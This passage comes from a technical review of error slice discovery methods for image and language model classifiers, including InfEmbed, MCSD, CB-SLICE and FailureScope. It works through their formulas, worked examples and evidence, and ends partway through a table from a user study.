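The influences of t on two test examples a and b therefore differ by μ(t) · (μ(a) − μ(b)). If μ(a) and μ(b) are close, every training example has nearly the same influence on both. So InfEmbed can cluster the short embeddings, and the members of a cluster will also have similar lists of influences. It uses K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. A variant keeps splitting clusters until it finds ones that are large enough, and on which the model's accuracy is low enough, to meet thresholds set by the user.

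The method takes errors into account without a setting like PlaneSpot's w or Domino's γ. If only the classifier's last layer counts, two examples tend to end up in the same slice when this product is large:

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

The vector y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, p contains the predicted probabilities, and x is the example's last-layer embedding. Suppose the classifier gives each of two waterbirds a 20% chance of being a waterbird. For both, y − p is (0.8, −0.8), and the first bracket is 1.28. If the classifier instead gave the second bird a 95% chance, the bracket would be only 0.08. Two failures are therefore linked much more strongly than a failure and a success, provided the images have similar embeddings.

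InfEmbed treats two errors as having "the same reason" only if the same training examples push both predictions in the same direction, which is narrower than what most people would mean by a shared cause. In the same formula, a landbird that the classifier calls a waterbird with 80% confidence has a y − p of (−0.8, 0.8), and the bracket with either misclassified waterbird is −1.28. InfEmbed, like PlaneSpot, would therefore tend to separate waterbirds on land from landbirds on water, even though their errors share a cause.

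Wang and colleagues tested the idea on errors with a known cause. They added a mark, such as a tag or a stripe, to the training X-rays of one age group in a bone-age dataset, but left the test images clean, so a model that relied on the mark would fail on that group. InfEmbed's worst slice consisted of X-rays from that group, and around 80% of the training examples that hurt performance on the slice most had the mark. This is good evidence that the method can trace an error to its source, at least when the source is a mark on every training image in a class.

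With ordinary data, a person still has to work out what the harmful training examples have in common. On ImageNet, InfEmbed found 25 slices with a combined accuracy of 34.9%, compared with 69% for the model overall. On a dataset of news articles, one slice contained 45 business stories that the model had classified as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Another contained 139 stories, mostly labelled "science and technology", that the model usually classified as business. These stories were about technology companies, so the model was arguably right and the labelling was the shared cause of the errors.

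On the benchmark built for Domino, InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and failure type. For rare groups in photographs, InfEmbed's precision was 0.65 and Domino's was 0.40. On a version of SpotCheck with fewer features, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted failures and PlaneSpot found 85%. But InfEmbed's false discovery rate was 15%, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot, so grouping errors by cause evidently doesn't prevent false discoveries.

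Wang and colleagues also report that InfEmbed's slices were more coherent than Domino's in 1,219 of the benchmark's 1,235 settings. They measured coherence by the spread of influence embeddings within each cluster, which InfEmbed's K-means step minimises. Domino doesn't use those embeddings, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method's slices would make more sense to a person.

### Manifold compactness, with a four-point example

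Manifold compactness measures coherence by appearance. Images in an embedding space tend to lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold. A straight line between two images can cut across empty space, so straight-line distance can be misleading when the images are far apart. Yu and colleagues rely only on short distances, which follow the surface well enough:

1. Compute an embedding of every image in the dataset, usually with CLIP.
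2. Draw a link from each image to each of its k nearest neighbours. The result is a nearest-neighbour graph.
3. Count the links that start and end inside the slice, and divide by the number of images in the slice.

compactness(S) = (links from a member of S to another member of S) / |S|

The result is the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. Suppose k is 2 and the slice contains A, B, C and D:

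| Image | Two nearest neighbours | Links inside the slice |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 2 |
| B | A, C | 2 |
| C | A, B | 2 |
| D | C, E | 1 |

There are seven internal links, so the compactness is 7/4 = 1.75 out of a possible 2. Replacing C and D with two unrelated images from the dataset would leave only the links between A and B and lower the compactness to 2/4 = 0.5.

Compactness depends on the size of the slice. The whole dataset has the highest possible score, because every neighbour of every image is inside it. Yu and colleagues therefore compare slices of equal size.

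They checked the score on groups from CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces. They expected a narrower group to be more coherent than a broader group that contains it, so "blond men", for example, should score higher than "men" or "blond people". To equalise the sizes, they drew 150 images at random from each group, computed the compactness, and averaged over 20 draws. Compactness increased on all twelve steps from a broader group to a narrower one. Variance, a standard measure of spread, should have decreased each time, but it increased on three.

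The increases are harder to interpret than they look. Sampling 150 images from a large group removes most of each image's neighbours, while sampling 150 from a small group removes few. If a group has N images and a share s of its members' ten nearest neighbours are also in the group, the expected score is

10 × s × 149 / (N − 1)

For all 19,867 validation images, this gives 0.075, close to the reported 0.07. Solving for s gives the last column below. The score for blond men follows from the percentage increases Yu and colleagues report.

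| Group | Images | Compactness of 150 images | Neighbours in the same group (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8,458 | 0.17 | 97% |
| Blond people | 3,056 | 0.35 | 72% |
| Blond women | 2,874 | 0.38 | 73% |
| Blond men | 182 | 3.19 | 39% |

Blond men score more than eight times as high on compactness as blond women, although a smaller share of their neighbours belong to their own group. Their score is high mainly because the group is small and most of its members remain after sampling. A random group of any size would score about 0.075, and the real groups score well above that, so the validation does show that compactness detects when members of a group are near one another. However, compactness can't rank groups of very different sizes by how coherent they are.

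### Searching for high loss and compactness together

Yu and colleagues also use compactness to search for slices. Their method, MCSD (Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery), gives each image a weight w between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ lossᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ linkᵢⱼ

The value of linkᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The weights can add up to at most a fixed fraction of the dataset, such as 5%. The images with the largest weights become the slice. To find another slice, MCSD removes these images and runs again.

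The first sum is larger when the images have high loss, the second is larger when more of them are neighbours, and λ sets the balance. Suppose each of the four images in the compact slice above has a loss of 1, and each image in the scattered slice with two internal links has a loss of 2. With λ = 1, the compact slice totals 4 + 7 = 11 and the scattered slice 8 + 2 = 10, so MCSD would choose the compact slice. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 7.5 and 9, so it would choose the scattered slice.

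Giving compactness some weight also seems to help a slice carry over to new data. Yu and colleagues found slices in one set of CelebA images, trained a small network to recognise their members, and used it to pick out similar images from a test set. For blond people, the classifier's accuracy on the test slice was 27.8% with λ = 0, when only loss counted. It fell to 18.1% with λ = 0.8, so the slice captured the failure better, but rose to 45.1% with λ = 3. High-loss images with nothing in common give the small network little to learn from, which would explain why λ = 0.8 worked better than λ = 0.

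On the 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark, MCSD did best on every measure that Yu and colleagues report. The table shows Precision@10, the share of a slice's ten most typical members that belong to the predefined group, alongside compactness with k = 10:

| Method | Precision@10: correlation | Precision@10: rare | Precision@10: noisy labels | Compactness: correlation | Compactness: rare | Compactness: noisy labels |
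|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 6.22 | 7.81 | 8.71 |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 4.14 | 4.06 | 5.53 |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% | 4.78 | 2.67 | 4.20 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 2.93 | 1.59 | 3.30 |

The compactness columns are weak evidence in MCSD's favour, because it is the only one of these methods that maximises compactness. Its lead in Precision@10 is more convincing, since MCSD has no access to the predefined groups. PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck, so its last place here is surprising and suggests that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the benchmark.

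Yu and colleagues argue that the table also validates compactness, because compactness usually ranks the four methods in the same order as Precision@10. The exception is correlation groups, where Spotlight's slices are more compact than Domino's but contain less of the predefined group. Spotlight looks for a region around a single centre, so its slices are probably compact whether or not they capture that group.

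Agreement on the other two failure types is encouraging, but it is based on averages over many settings for only four methods. The comparison doesn't test whether the more compact of two slices from one method is more likely to be a real failure, which is what a developer with an unmatched slice wants to know.

### CB-SLICE's informativeness score

Konforti and colleagues designed a score for exactly this kind of choice. CB-SLICE can return more slices than a person has time to inspect, and its slice informativeness score decides which to show first. It combines three quantities:

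- Misprediction coherence measures agreement on the wrong answer. It is 1 if the model gave every member the same label and 0 if the predictions are spread evenly over all the labels.
- Semantic compactness measures closeness to the slice's centre. It is the average cosine similarity between the members' concept scores and the centre, with 1 meaning that they all point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated to it.
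- A size factor penalises small slices.

Yu and colleagues abbreviate manifold compactness to "MC", which is also Konforti and colleagues' abbreviation for misprediction coherence, so the full names are safer. The formulas are:

misprediction coherence = 1 − (entropy of the predicted labels) / log(number of labels)

size factor = 1 − e^(−n/τ)

informativeness = size factor × ½ × [misprediction coherence + (1 + semantic compactness)/2]

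Here n is the size of the slice, counting uncertain members fractionally, and the user chooses τ. Entropy measures how spread out the labels are.

Suppose a slice contains 20 errors from the network that adds two digits, which has seven possible answers. The network answered 5 on 18 of them and 4 on the other two. The entropy is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325, and log 7 is 1.946, so the misprediction coherence is 1 − 0.325/1.946 = 0.83. If the semantic compactness is 0.8, it rescales to 0.9. With τ = 10, the size factor is 1 − e⁻² = 0.86, and the informativeness is 0.86 × (0.83 + 0.9)/2, about 0.75. A slice of five errors with the same coherence and compactness would score 0.34.

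The score works less well when there are only two labels. On Waterbirds, every misclassified landbird has the same wrong label, so any slice of misclassified landbirds has a perfect misprediction coherence of 1. A slice containing all 38 of them would score at least 0.73 with τ = 10, even if its semantic compactness were zero. That is nearly as high as the digit slice's score, and it comes from sorting the errors by true class.

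Some evidence suggests that the score tracks slice quality. When Konforti and colleagues restricted the clustering to the concepts that contribute most to errors, the informativeness score, Precision@10 and matched group frequency all improved. But as with manifold compactness, this compares versions of a method, so it doesn't establish that a high-scoring unmatched slice is more likely to be a real failure than a low-scoring one. The score also ignores correctly classified images, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often the model fails on the wider group that a slice seems to represent.

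### FailureScope: testing a clustering against chance

None of these scores has an obvious threshold, so it is hard to tell whether a compactness of 4 or an informativeness of 0.7 is high enough to be meaningful. One way to find out is to compare the score with what it would be if the data had no structure.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) runs such a test on language models, using tasks from six benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Saban recorded which of 18 models passed each task and kept the 1,253 tasks failed by at least one of four frontier models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. Each task's embedding consists mostly of the models' passes and failures on it, with a small contribution from its text. Tasks that the same models fail therefore tend to cluster together, which is an indirect form of coherence by cause.

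The test uses the silhouette score. For one task, let a be the average distance to the other tasks in its cluster and b the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 for a task deep inside a well-separated cluster and negative for a task that is closer to another cluster than to its own. Saban averaged it over the clustering and then did the following 1,000 times:

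1. Keep every task's cluster label fixed.
2. Shuffle each model's results among the tasks. The model's pass rate stays the same, but any tendency for models to fail on the same tasks disappears.
3. Rebuild the embeddings and recompute the average silhouette.

The real data scored 0.140. The shuffled data averaged −0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.011, and none of the 1,000 shuffles reached the real score, so p < 0.001. The clusters reflect more than the models' individual pass rates.

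The test is easier to pass than the p-value suggests. The algorithm fitted its clusters to the real data, and the test then applied the same labels to the shuffled data. A clustering algorithm can find fairly tight clusters even in noise, so a fairer comparison would cluster each shuffled dataset again. Saban didn't do this because it would have taken too much computation.

Missing data may also account for some of the structure. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the benchmarks, and 55.2% of the entries were missing. Saban filled each gap with the model's average, so any two tasks missing results from the same model got identical values for that model. Shuffling breaks up these artificial matches along with the real ones. The silhouette is very sensitive to the filling method, rising from 0.119 in the main analysis to 0.774 when zeros replaced the averages.

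Even a perfect version of the test would assess only the clustering as a whole. The silhouette is an average over more than a thousand tasks, so a few tight clusters can lift it well above chance while others are close to random. Saban's check of the cluster names suggests that quality varies this much. GPT-5.4 named the clusters in an earlier version of the taxonomy, and a smaller model judged whether sampled tasks fitted the names. Overall, 54.7% did, compared with 93.3% for arithmetic clusters and 30.0% for the parts of the largest cluster.

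A real cluster can also come from faulty scoring rather than a weakness in the models. All four frontier models failed 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems). Models this capable should solve most of these tasks, so a scoring fault seems the likelier explanation. Tasks that a faulty scorer marks wrong for every model would have nearly identical lists of failures and so form a very coherent cluster.

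A researcher could test one cluster by comparing its score with the best scores the same algorithm achieves on shuffled data. That would account for chance, including the effect of picking the best of 25 clusters. Someone would still have to read the tasks to find out whether the models or the scorer had failed.

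## Explaining an unmatched slice by inspection

Scores can help a developer decide which unmatched slices to look at first, but someone still has to examine them and work out what went wrong. Konforti and colleagues did this for CB-SLICE, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They evaluated unmatched slices only qualitatively because, without an answer key, there is no agreed metric for comparing different methods' explanations of a slice.

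They used the informativeness score to pick matched and unmatched slices from each benchmark. For each slice, they showed the two images most likely to belong to it, the network's wrong answer, and five keywords, coloured to show which concepts the network got right. They also showed the keywords that two other methods, Bias-to-Text and Domino, produced for the same slice.

### How CB-SLICE chooses its keywords

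CB-SLICE relies on interventions, which overwrite one of the bottleneck model's predicted concepts to see what changes. It uses them twice.

It first looks for the concepts whose change most alters the prediction. If the network gives a concept probability c, the concept's score for one image is

(1 − c) × D(prediction with the concept absent, original prediction) + c × D(prediction with the concept present, original prediction)

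D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the network gives a landbird an 80% chance of being a waterbird and a 70% chance of being medium-sized. The label predictor receives only a yes or a no for each concept. It already receives a yes for "medium-sized", so setting that concept to "present" changes nothing. If setting it to "absent" lowers the waterbird probability to 30%, the divergence is 0.58. Multiplying this by the 30% chance that the bird is not medium-sized gives a score of 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.17.

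CB-SLICE averages these scores over the misclassified images of each true class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. The weighting favours concepts predicted with low confidence, so the filter can miss a confident mistake. For example, if the network gave a 99% probability that the bird was medium-sized, the score would be only 0.006, although removing the concept would change the answer just as much. On the digit-adding task, the filter removes nothing because there are only nine concepts.

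Next, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images by fitting a Gaussian mixture to the logits of the selected concepts, log(c / (1 − c)). Two extra terms in the objective favor clusters whose members share both true and predicted concepts, so the images in a cluster tend to have the same kind of concept error.

Finally, CB-SLICE repeats the intervention but measures how much each change alters the probability that the image belongs to its slice. The five concepts with the largest average effect become the keywords, each marked as present or absent.

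The keywords are therefore less closely tied to the error than they look. They are the concepts that hold the slice together, and only the first filter connects them to the network's predictions. A more direct test would be to correct the misread concept in every image and count how many labels become right, which Konforti and colleagues do not report for their cases. Their evidence is of four kinds:

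| Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Images | What the most typical members look like |
| Keywords | Which listed concepts distinguish the slice, and whether the network got them right |
| Intervention | Whether changing a concept alters the prediction or moves images out of the slice |
| Dataset frequencies | Whether the network could have learned the association from its training data |

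### Keywords from outside the network

Bias-to-Text, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets its keywords from captions. One model writes a caption for each image, a standard algorithm extracts keywords from the captions, and CLIP scores them:

score(keyword) = similarity to the misclassified images − similarity to the correctly classified images

Konforti and colleagues adapted the method to a slice by restricting the first term to misclassified images in that slice. Domino also relies on CLIP, but it selects from a fixed list of phrases. Konforti and colleagues built that list from CB-SLICE's own concepts, using templates such as "A photo of a bird with...".

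Neither method looks inside the network, so a keyword can describe the images accurately and have nothing to do with the error. It can also describe the images poorly, especially unusual ones. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested automatic descriptions on 57 pairs of chest X-ray collections whose differences radiologists had validated. A general-purpose system ranked the right difference first in about 2% of pairs, and their own system, adapted to radiology, did so in 47%. Replacing CLIP with a similar model trained on chest X-rays, one of their changes, raised accuracy from 10% to 29%. Much of the problem with outside keywords may therefore come from using a model with little training on the subject.

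### The 3 that the network read as a 2

The digit-adding network works on MNIST-Sum, a dataset of pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3. In the unmatched slice of misread 3s, it answered 5 when the sum was 6, which only two 3s can make.

The two images show what kind of 3 the network got wrong. The keywords show that the mistake was on the right, where the network predicted a 2 and ruled out a 3. Konforti and colleagues take this combination as a sign of systematic confusion rather than uncertainty. The keyword for ruling out a 3 adds little, though, because every training image has exactly one digit on the right. A network that has learned this will usually rule out a 3 whenever it is confident of a 2.

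The causal step is unusually convincing here because misreading a 3 as a 2 fully explains the wrong answer, 3 + 2 = 5. Changing the digit back to a 3 should nearly always give 6.

It is less clear that a group of inputs is failing. There is no frequency check for this slice in the paper, but its accuracy figures for each pair of digits allow one. For the jointly trained model they imply:

| Images | Correct | Accuracy |
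|---|---|---|
| All validation images | 3,652 of 3,775 | 96.7% |
| Any pair with a 3 on the right | 979 of 1,000 | 97.9% |
| Two 3s | 238 of 250 | 95.2% |

The network does slightly better on right-hand 3s than on the data as a whole, so "right-hand 3s" is not an error slice, even though it describes the errors. Konforti and colleagues suggest that certain visual variants of 3 overlap with 2 in the network's representation. This is plausible, but nobody has described those variants well enough to measure how often the network fails on them. Another slice, in which the network read the 2 in "0, 2" as a 0, has the same limitation. For the jointly trained model, it can contain at most seven of the 250 "0, 2" pairs.

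The keywords are more informative when the network gets all of them right. One matched slice contains pairs of 1s that are not coloured red, which make up only 10% of the pairs of 1s. The network recognised both digits but still gave the wrong sum, so the fault must lie in the step from concepts to label. It also recognised pairs of 2s, which are rare in training too, but added them up to 5. A developer would probably fix a misread digit differently from a rare combination, and ordinary keywords would not distinguish the two.

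### Landbirds that the network took for medium-sized birds

The unmatched Waterbirds slice is the group of misclassified landbirds whose size the network also got wrong. A reader can't see the size error in the images, which show only the birds and their surroundings. The reader learns of it from the keywords, which can include it because the dataset has a size annotation for each bird to compare with the prediction.

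Konforti and colleagues then checked how often size and class occur together. The first two rows below are calculated from their counts of training images, and the other two are figures they report.

| Birds | Share that are waterbirds |
|---|---|
| All | 23% |
| Over water | 85% |
| Medium-sized | about 94% |
| Medium-sized, on a lake | about 100% |

The last row is roughly what the other rows predict, so it doesn't require a special bias against medium-sized landbirds on lakes. A water background multiplies the odds that a bird is a waterbird by 19, from 0.30 to 5.7. The odds for a medium-sized bird are about 19 to 1 (94 to 5). If size and background are independent within each class, the odds for a medium-sized bird over water are about 360 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. The label predictor also can't contain a separate rule for the combination, because its single layer just adds up a weight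 for each concept.

The frequencies make the wrong answer plausible, but they do not explain why the network got the size wrong. Whether the failure is new depends on the cause of that error.

Konforti and colleagues argue that the background alone does not determine failure, because the network still classified most landbirds on water correctly. But it classified 99.7% of landbirds on land correctly, so the water background is part of the cause. Either the network rarely misjudges the size of landbirds on land, which would suggest that water causes the misjudgement, or it misjudges their size there too but usually still gets the class right. Most medium-sized birds in the training images are waterbirds over water, so the network could easily have learned to use water as a cue for size.

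The slice therefore looks like a more detailed description of the known background bias rather than a new failure. It may be unmatched only because another slice better matched landbirds on water. Because of how Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset, it would be easy to test this directly by pasting the same birds onto land and checking whether the network still identifies them as medium-sized.

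Another slice of misclassified landbirds has the keywords "medium size", "no small size", "no black bill" and "no forest". The rival methods produced background words such as "beach" and "ocean", which reasonably describe the known bias. CB-SLICE also identifies the bird features that the model misread. Konforti and colleagues support this with frequencies of about 0 for landbirds and 0.15 for waterbirds, which make sense as the share of each class that has all three bird features. The paper writes them as the probability of each class given those features, but those two probabilities would have to add up to 1.

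### Women whom the network classified as men

The CelebA task was to predict a person's sex from a photograph of their face. For an unmatched slice of misclassified women, Bias-to-Text produced the keyword "native" and Domino produced "man". Konforti and colleagues warn that such explanations could mislead anyone trying to fix the network and so perpetuate existing inequalities.

Domino's keyword, "man", is a poor explanation because it more or less repeats the network's mistake. Domino subtracts the average embedding for women, which leaves the direction in which these faces differ from other women's. If CLIP also represents these faces as more like men's, a phrase about men will fit that direction best. The list of available phrases also had a male and a female version of every concept, so about half of them were about men.

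This comparison is good evidence that outside keywords can fail badly. It is much weaker evidence that CB-SLICE's own keywords identify the cause, because the paper reports no intervention on the prediction and no frequency check for this slice.

The slice may not be new either. The paper lists women with heavy makeup as one of CelebA's predefined error groups, but the jointly trained model recognised 98.2% of women wearing lipstick and only 70.7% of those without it, which suggests that the model fails more often on women without makeup. If the answer key contained women with heavy makeup, a slice of women without makeup would count as unmatched even though it captured a known failure.

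Konforti and colleagues do report frequencies for the matched group, blond men. About 1.5% of men have blond hair and no big nose, compared with about 22% of women. In the training set, 2.0% of the men and 24% of the women have blond hair, so the second keyword, no big nose, adds very little to the rarity that explains the errors.

### What depends on the concepts and the model

CB-SLICE always returns five keywords from its concept list, even when the real cause is not on it. For Waterbirds, the list has 112 bird features and four backgrounds. If the network were reacting to the sharp edge around a pasted bird, for example, CB-SLICE could only return keywords from this list, such as wing colours and bill shapes. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy concepts may make the method less effective.

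CB-SLICE also sometimes depends on an outside model. For MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, CLIP assigned the concept labels used to train the network. CB-SLICE's keywords for this dataset therefore reflect what the network learned to predict, including CLIP's mistakes.

An explanation that holds for a concept bottleneck model also need not hold for an ordinary network trained on the same images. The two can differ a great deal in where they fail:

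| Group | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck model (joint) |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 95.6% | 69.8% |
| Women without lipstick | 95.1% | 70.7% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 38.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 63.6% |
| Two 3s | 84.8% | 95.2% |

The ordinary network has little trouble with blond men, so explaining why the bottleneck model fails on them explains a weakness the ordinary network mostly lacks. The ordinary network does have trouble with pairs of 3s, but it may misread them for different reasons than the bottleneck model does. Konforti and colleagues suggest using the bottleneck model to study a dataset, which is reasonable, but a developer who plans to deploy another network would have to check each finding on that network. They also mention building the bottleneck on top of the existing network, which would make the two models more similar but wouldn't guarantee that they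 fail for the same reasons.

### Typical examples and random samples

The two images shown for each slice are its most typical members, so they tend to look more alike than the rest. In the same paper's benchmarks, someone who saw only the most typical images would have thought the slices much more uniform than they were. For the ordinary Waterbirds network, 53% of the ten most typical images in Domino's matched slices belonged to the predefined group, but only 5% of all the images in those slices did. For CB-SLICE on CelebA, with a sequentially trained model, the figures were 92% and 66%.

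In the case studies for their method, MCSD, Yu and colleagues showed random images from MCSD's slice beside random images from Domino's slice, the images with the highest loss, and random images from the whole class. The comparison with the whole class matters most, because a feature shared by the images in a slice is interesting only if it is less common elsewhere.

| Task and class | What the MCSD sample had in common | Score on the slice | Score on the class |
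|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour: blond | All men | 33.8% | 76.4% |
| Hair colour: not blond | Women in vintage styles | 75.7% | 98.2% |
| Chest X-rays: healthy | Left side views | 63.3% | 91.0% |
| Street scenes: pedestrians | Taken at night | 53.8% | 71.4% |
| Street scenes: traffic lights | Taken at night | 57.3% | 69.2% |

The scores are accuracies, except for the street scenes, where they are average precision, a standard measure for object detection.

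If all n images in a random sample from a slice have a certain feature, then with 95% confidence at least 0.05^(1/n) of the slice has it. This lower bound is only 55% for five images and 86% for 20, which is about how many Yu and colleagues show for each slice in their appendix. The calculation assumes that someone chose the feature before looking at the images, but people usually notice it afterwards, and any five faces nearly always have something in common.

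Comparing a slice with the whole class can change whether a shared feature seems notable. All five sampled X-rays in MCSD's slice of ill patients were frontal views. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used a more richly annotated version of the same dataset, and 85% of its test images were frontal. At that rate, five random X-rays would all be frontal 44% of the time, so the pattern is barely worth mentioning. Five side views, as in the slice of healthy patients, would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such samples.

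Yu and colleagues used ChatGPT to help explain an MCSD slice of toxic online comments. The network had recognised 25.2% of the slice as toxic, compared with 61.2% of toxic comments overall. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the whole toxic class, and asked for the main difference. It described the slice as historical and ethical discussion that criticised conservatism and defended marginalised groups. The researchers then read the comments themselves and agreed that most were positive about minorities. This check is sensible, but it would be better done by people who had not seen ChatGPT's description.

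### What experts notice

The person inspecting a slice may lack the knowledge to interpret it. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted a failure by flipping 30% of the positive labels on frontal chest X-rays, then looked for words that were more common in the reports and metadata of misclassified images. The word "portable" came up repeatedly. Portable X-rays are typically frontal views, so the word was a correct clue to the planted failure, but a machine-learning researcher who didn't know this could easily have dismissed it as irrelevant.

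*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that clusters an object detector's errors by the object and its surroundings, then uses language models to write an explanation of each cluster. Six experts with experience building object detectors for driver assistance and automated driving reviewed the discovered slices. None had seen the tool before. After a ten-minute tutorial, each expert explored the slices for half an hour while thinking aloud.

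One slice for a car detector came from airports. According to the generated explanation, the detector mistook trucks and aeroplanes for cars, and missed cars blocked by trucks or luggage carts. The experts agreed but found other causes too. One expert noticed that the detector had correctly detected a car that the human labeller had missed. In another slice, mostly about buses, an expert found trucks labelled as cars and separated them from the rest.

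This is useful evidence that experts can correct a slice and its explanation. Their agreement is harder to interpret because they could already see the explanation. If the experts had first written their own explanations, Yan and colleagues could have counted how often they independently reached the same conclusion. They seem unlikely to have always done so, since Johnson and colleagues found that people can form different hypotheses from the same slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues also note that earlier inspections often revealed slices that made no sense to a domain expert.

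Clinicians have more often reviewed individual errors. In *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images*, a neurosurgeon reviewed all 262 scans that a tumour classifier got wrong, out of 15,595. He thought the model's answer was reasonable for 83 of them, given a single image, and that he would have been unsure about five more. Another 27 were very noisy. For *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of AI models on real patient cases, a clinician analysed every failing response and a panel checked the analyses. This yielded 18 recurring failure modes. Both reviews began with individual errors, so neither shows whether clinicians would find an algorithm's slices meaningful.

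The X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues comes closer, but it uses metadata in place of clinicians. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide the test images for a classifier of enlarged hearts into 15 groups, then measured how strongly each recorded attribute, such as age, sex or the presence of a medical device, was associated with each group. Seven of the 15 group descriptions include the word "unknown". Two groups had similar profiles, dominated by medical devices, but the classifier detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that domain experts investigate such cases.

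The group with the lowest accuracy, 61%, is described as "positive preds", meaning that the classifier nearly always predicted an enlarged heart for these patients. Like Domino's "man", this describes the model's output rather than what the patients have in common.

### What a report of an inspection should disclose

Medical reporting guidelines increasingly ask for results on patient subgroups, and Bissoto and colleagues name TRIPOD+AI, FUTURE-AI and PROBAST+AI as examples. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) report such results for groups that an algorithm found, using a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Their table gives a definition, number of patients, performance score and confidence interval for each of 13 groups. The model performed worst on a group of 562 patients with anaemia and a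 nonspecific lung disease, scoring 0.81 (0.78 to 0.84), compared with 0.986 for all patients. They also corrected for having tested many groups.

That format suits groups defined by recorded attributes. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) adds that audits should report statistical power, since a small group may show no significant gap simply because it is small. A slice that someone has interpreted by eye needs further information, because the reader has to judge the interpretation too:

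| What to disclose | What a reader could not otherwise judge |
|---|---|
| How many slices the method returned, and how the researchers chose the ones they show | Whether the example is typical or the best of many |
| The size of the slice, and a random sample beside one from the same class | Whether the shared feature is common in the slice and unusual elsewhere |
| The model's accuracy on everything that fits the description, with counts and an interval | Whether the described group underperforms at all |
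| The list or model that supplied the keywords | Which causes the method had no way to name |
| Which model the explanation is about, and the result of correcting the suspected cause | Whether the explanation accounts for the errors, and in which model |
| Who interpreted the slice, what they had already seen, and where they disagreed | Whether the interpretation depends on one person or on a suggested answer |
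| The slices that nobody could explain | How often inspection fails |

The accuracy row alone can change how a finding looks. For the misread 3, the entry for pairs of 3s would be 238 correct out of 250, with a 95% interval from about 92% to 97%. This interval includes the jointly trained model's overall accuracy of 96.7%.

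## Testing whether the described failure is real

A model's accuracy on a slice is a poor guide to its accuracy on the group that the slice seems to represent. Slice discovery methods look for errors, so they tend to pick out the model's failures on a group and leave out many of its successes. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method could return only the 10% that the model misses, and anyone looking at that slice would think the model always fails on zebras with people.

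Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of zebras, 200 of which also show people, and the model recognises 90% of the zebras either way:

| Images | Recognised | Accuracy | Gap from all zebras |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slice: 20 missed zebras with people | 0 of 20 | 0% | 90 points |
| All zebras with people | 180 of 200 | 90% | 0 points |
| All zebras | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | |

The slice is coherent, because every image in it shows a zebra with people, but the model has no particular trouble with such images. A less extreme slice, with the 20 misses and 20 of the successes, would also mislead. Its accuracy would be 50%, and the gap would still be 40 points. CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, so all of its slices have 0% accuracy, however accurate the model is on the wider group.

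The remedy is to collect new images using only the description, without looking at the model's results on them. This model would recognise about 90 of 100 new photographs of zebras with people, give or take six, and the apparent gap would disappear. If it recognised only 60, the failure would be real.

### The user study by Johnson and colleagues

Johnson and colleagues ran this kind of check on descriptions that people wrote after looking at slices. User studies of slice discovery often measure something easier, such as which tool people prefer. In the *HiBug2* (2025) study, four practitioners chose between two debugging tools on criteria such as coherence and insight. Their preferences are useful for designing a tool, but they don't establish that the slices were right.

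The model was a ResNet-18 that recognised objects in COCO photographs. Johnson and colleagues planted no failures, and they held back 75% of the photographs to give the methods plenty to search. They picked five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and took the top four slices for each from PlaneSpot and from Domino. As a baseline, they made four sets of randomly chosen misses for each object. This gave 60 slices, 20 from each source.

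The 15 participants were computer science students with some background in machine learning. Each described 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people described each slice, giving 180 descriptions. Participants first saw 40 random images of the object, then the 20 most typical images in the slice, with the model's misses outlined in red. They described one group that covered as many of the 20 as possible, marked the images that matched their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

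To test a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to it. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really matched, following written criteria consistent with the images the participant had marked. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photograph had to show at least one person, with food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. The people doing this did not know which method lay behind a description or how the model had done on the images. They then calculated

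gap = accuracy on the 100 images most similar to "a photo of [object]" − accuracy on the matching images

and counted the description as correct if the gap exceeded 20 percentage points. They excluded 44 descriptions because they could not find at least 15 matching images.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Average number of the 20 images that fitted |
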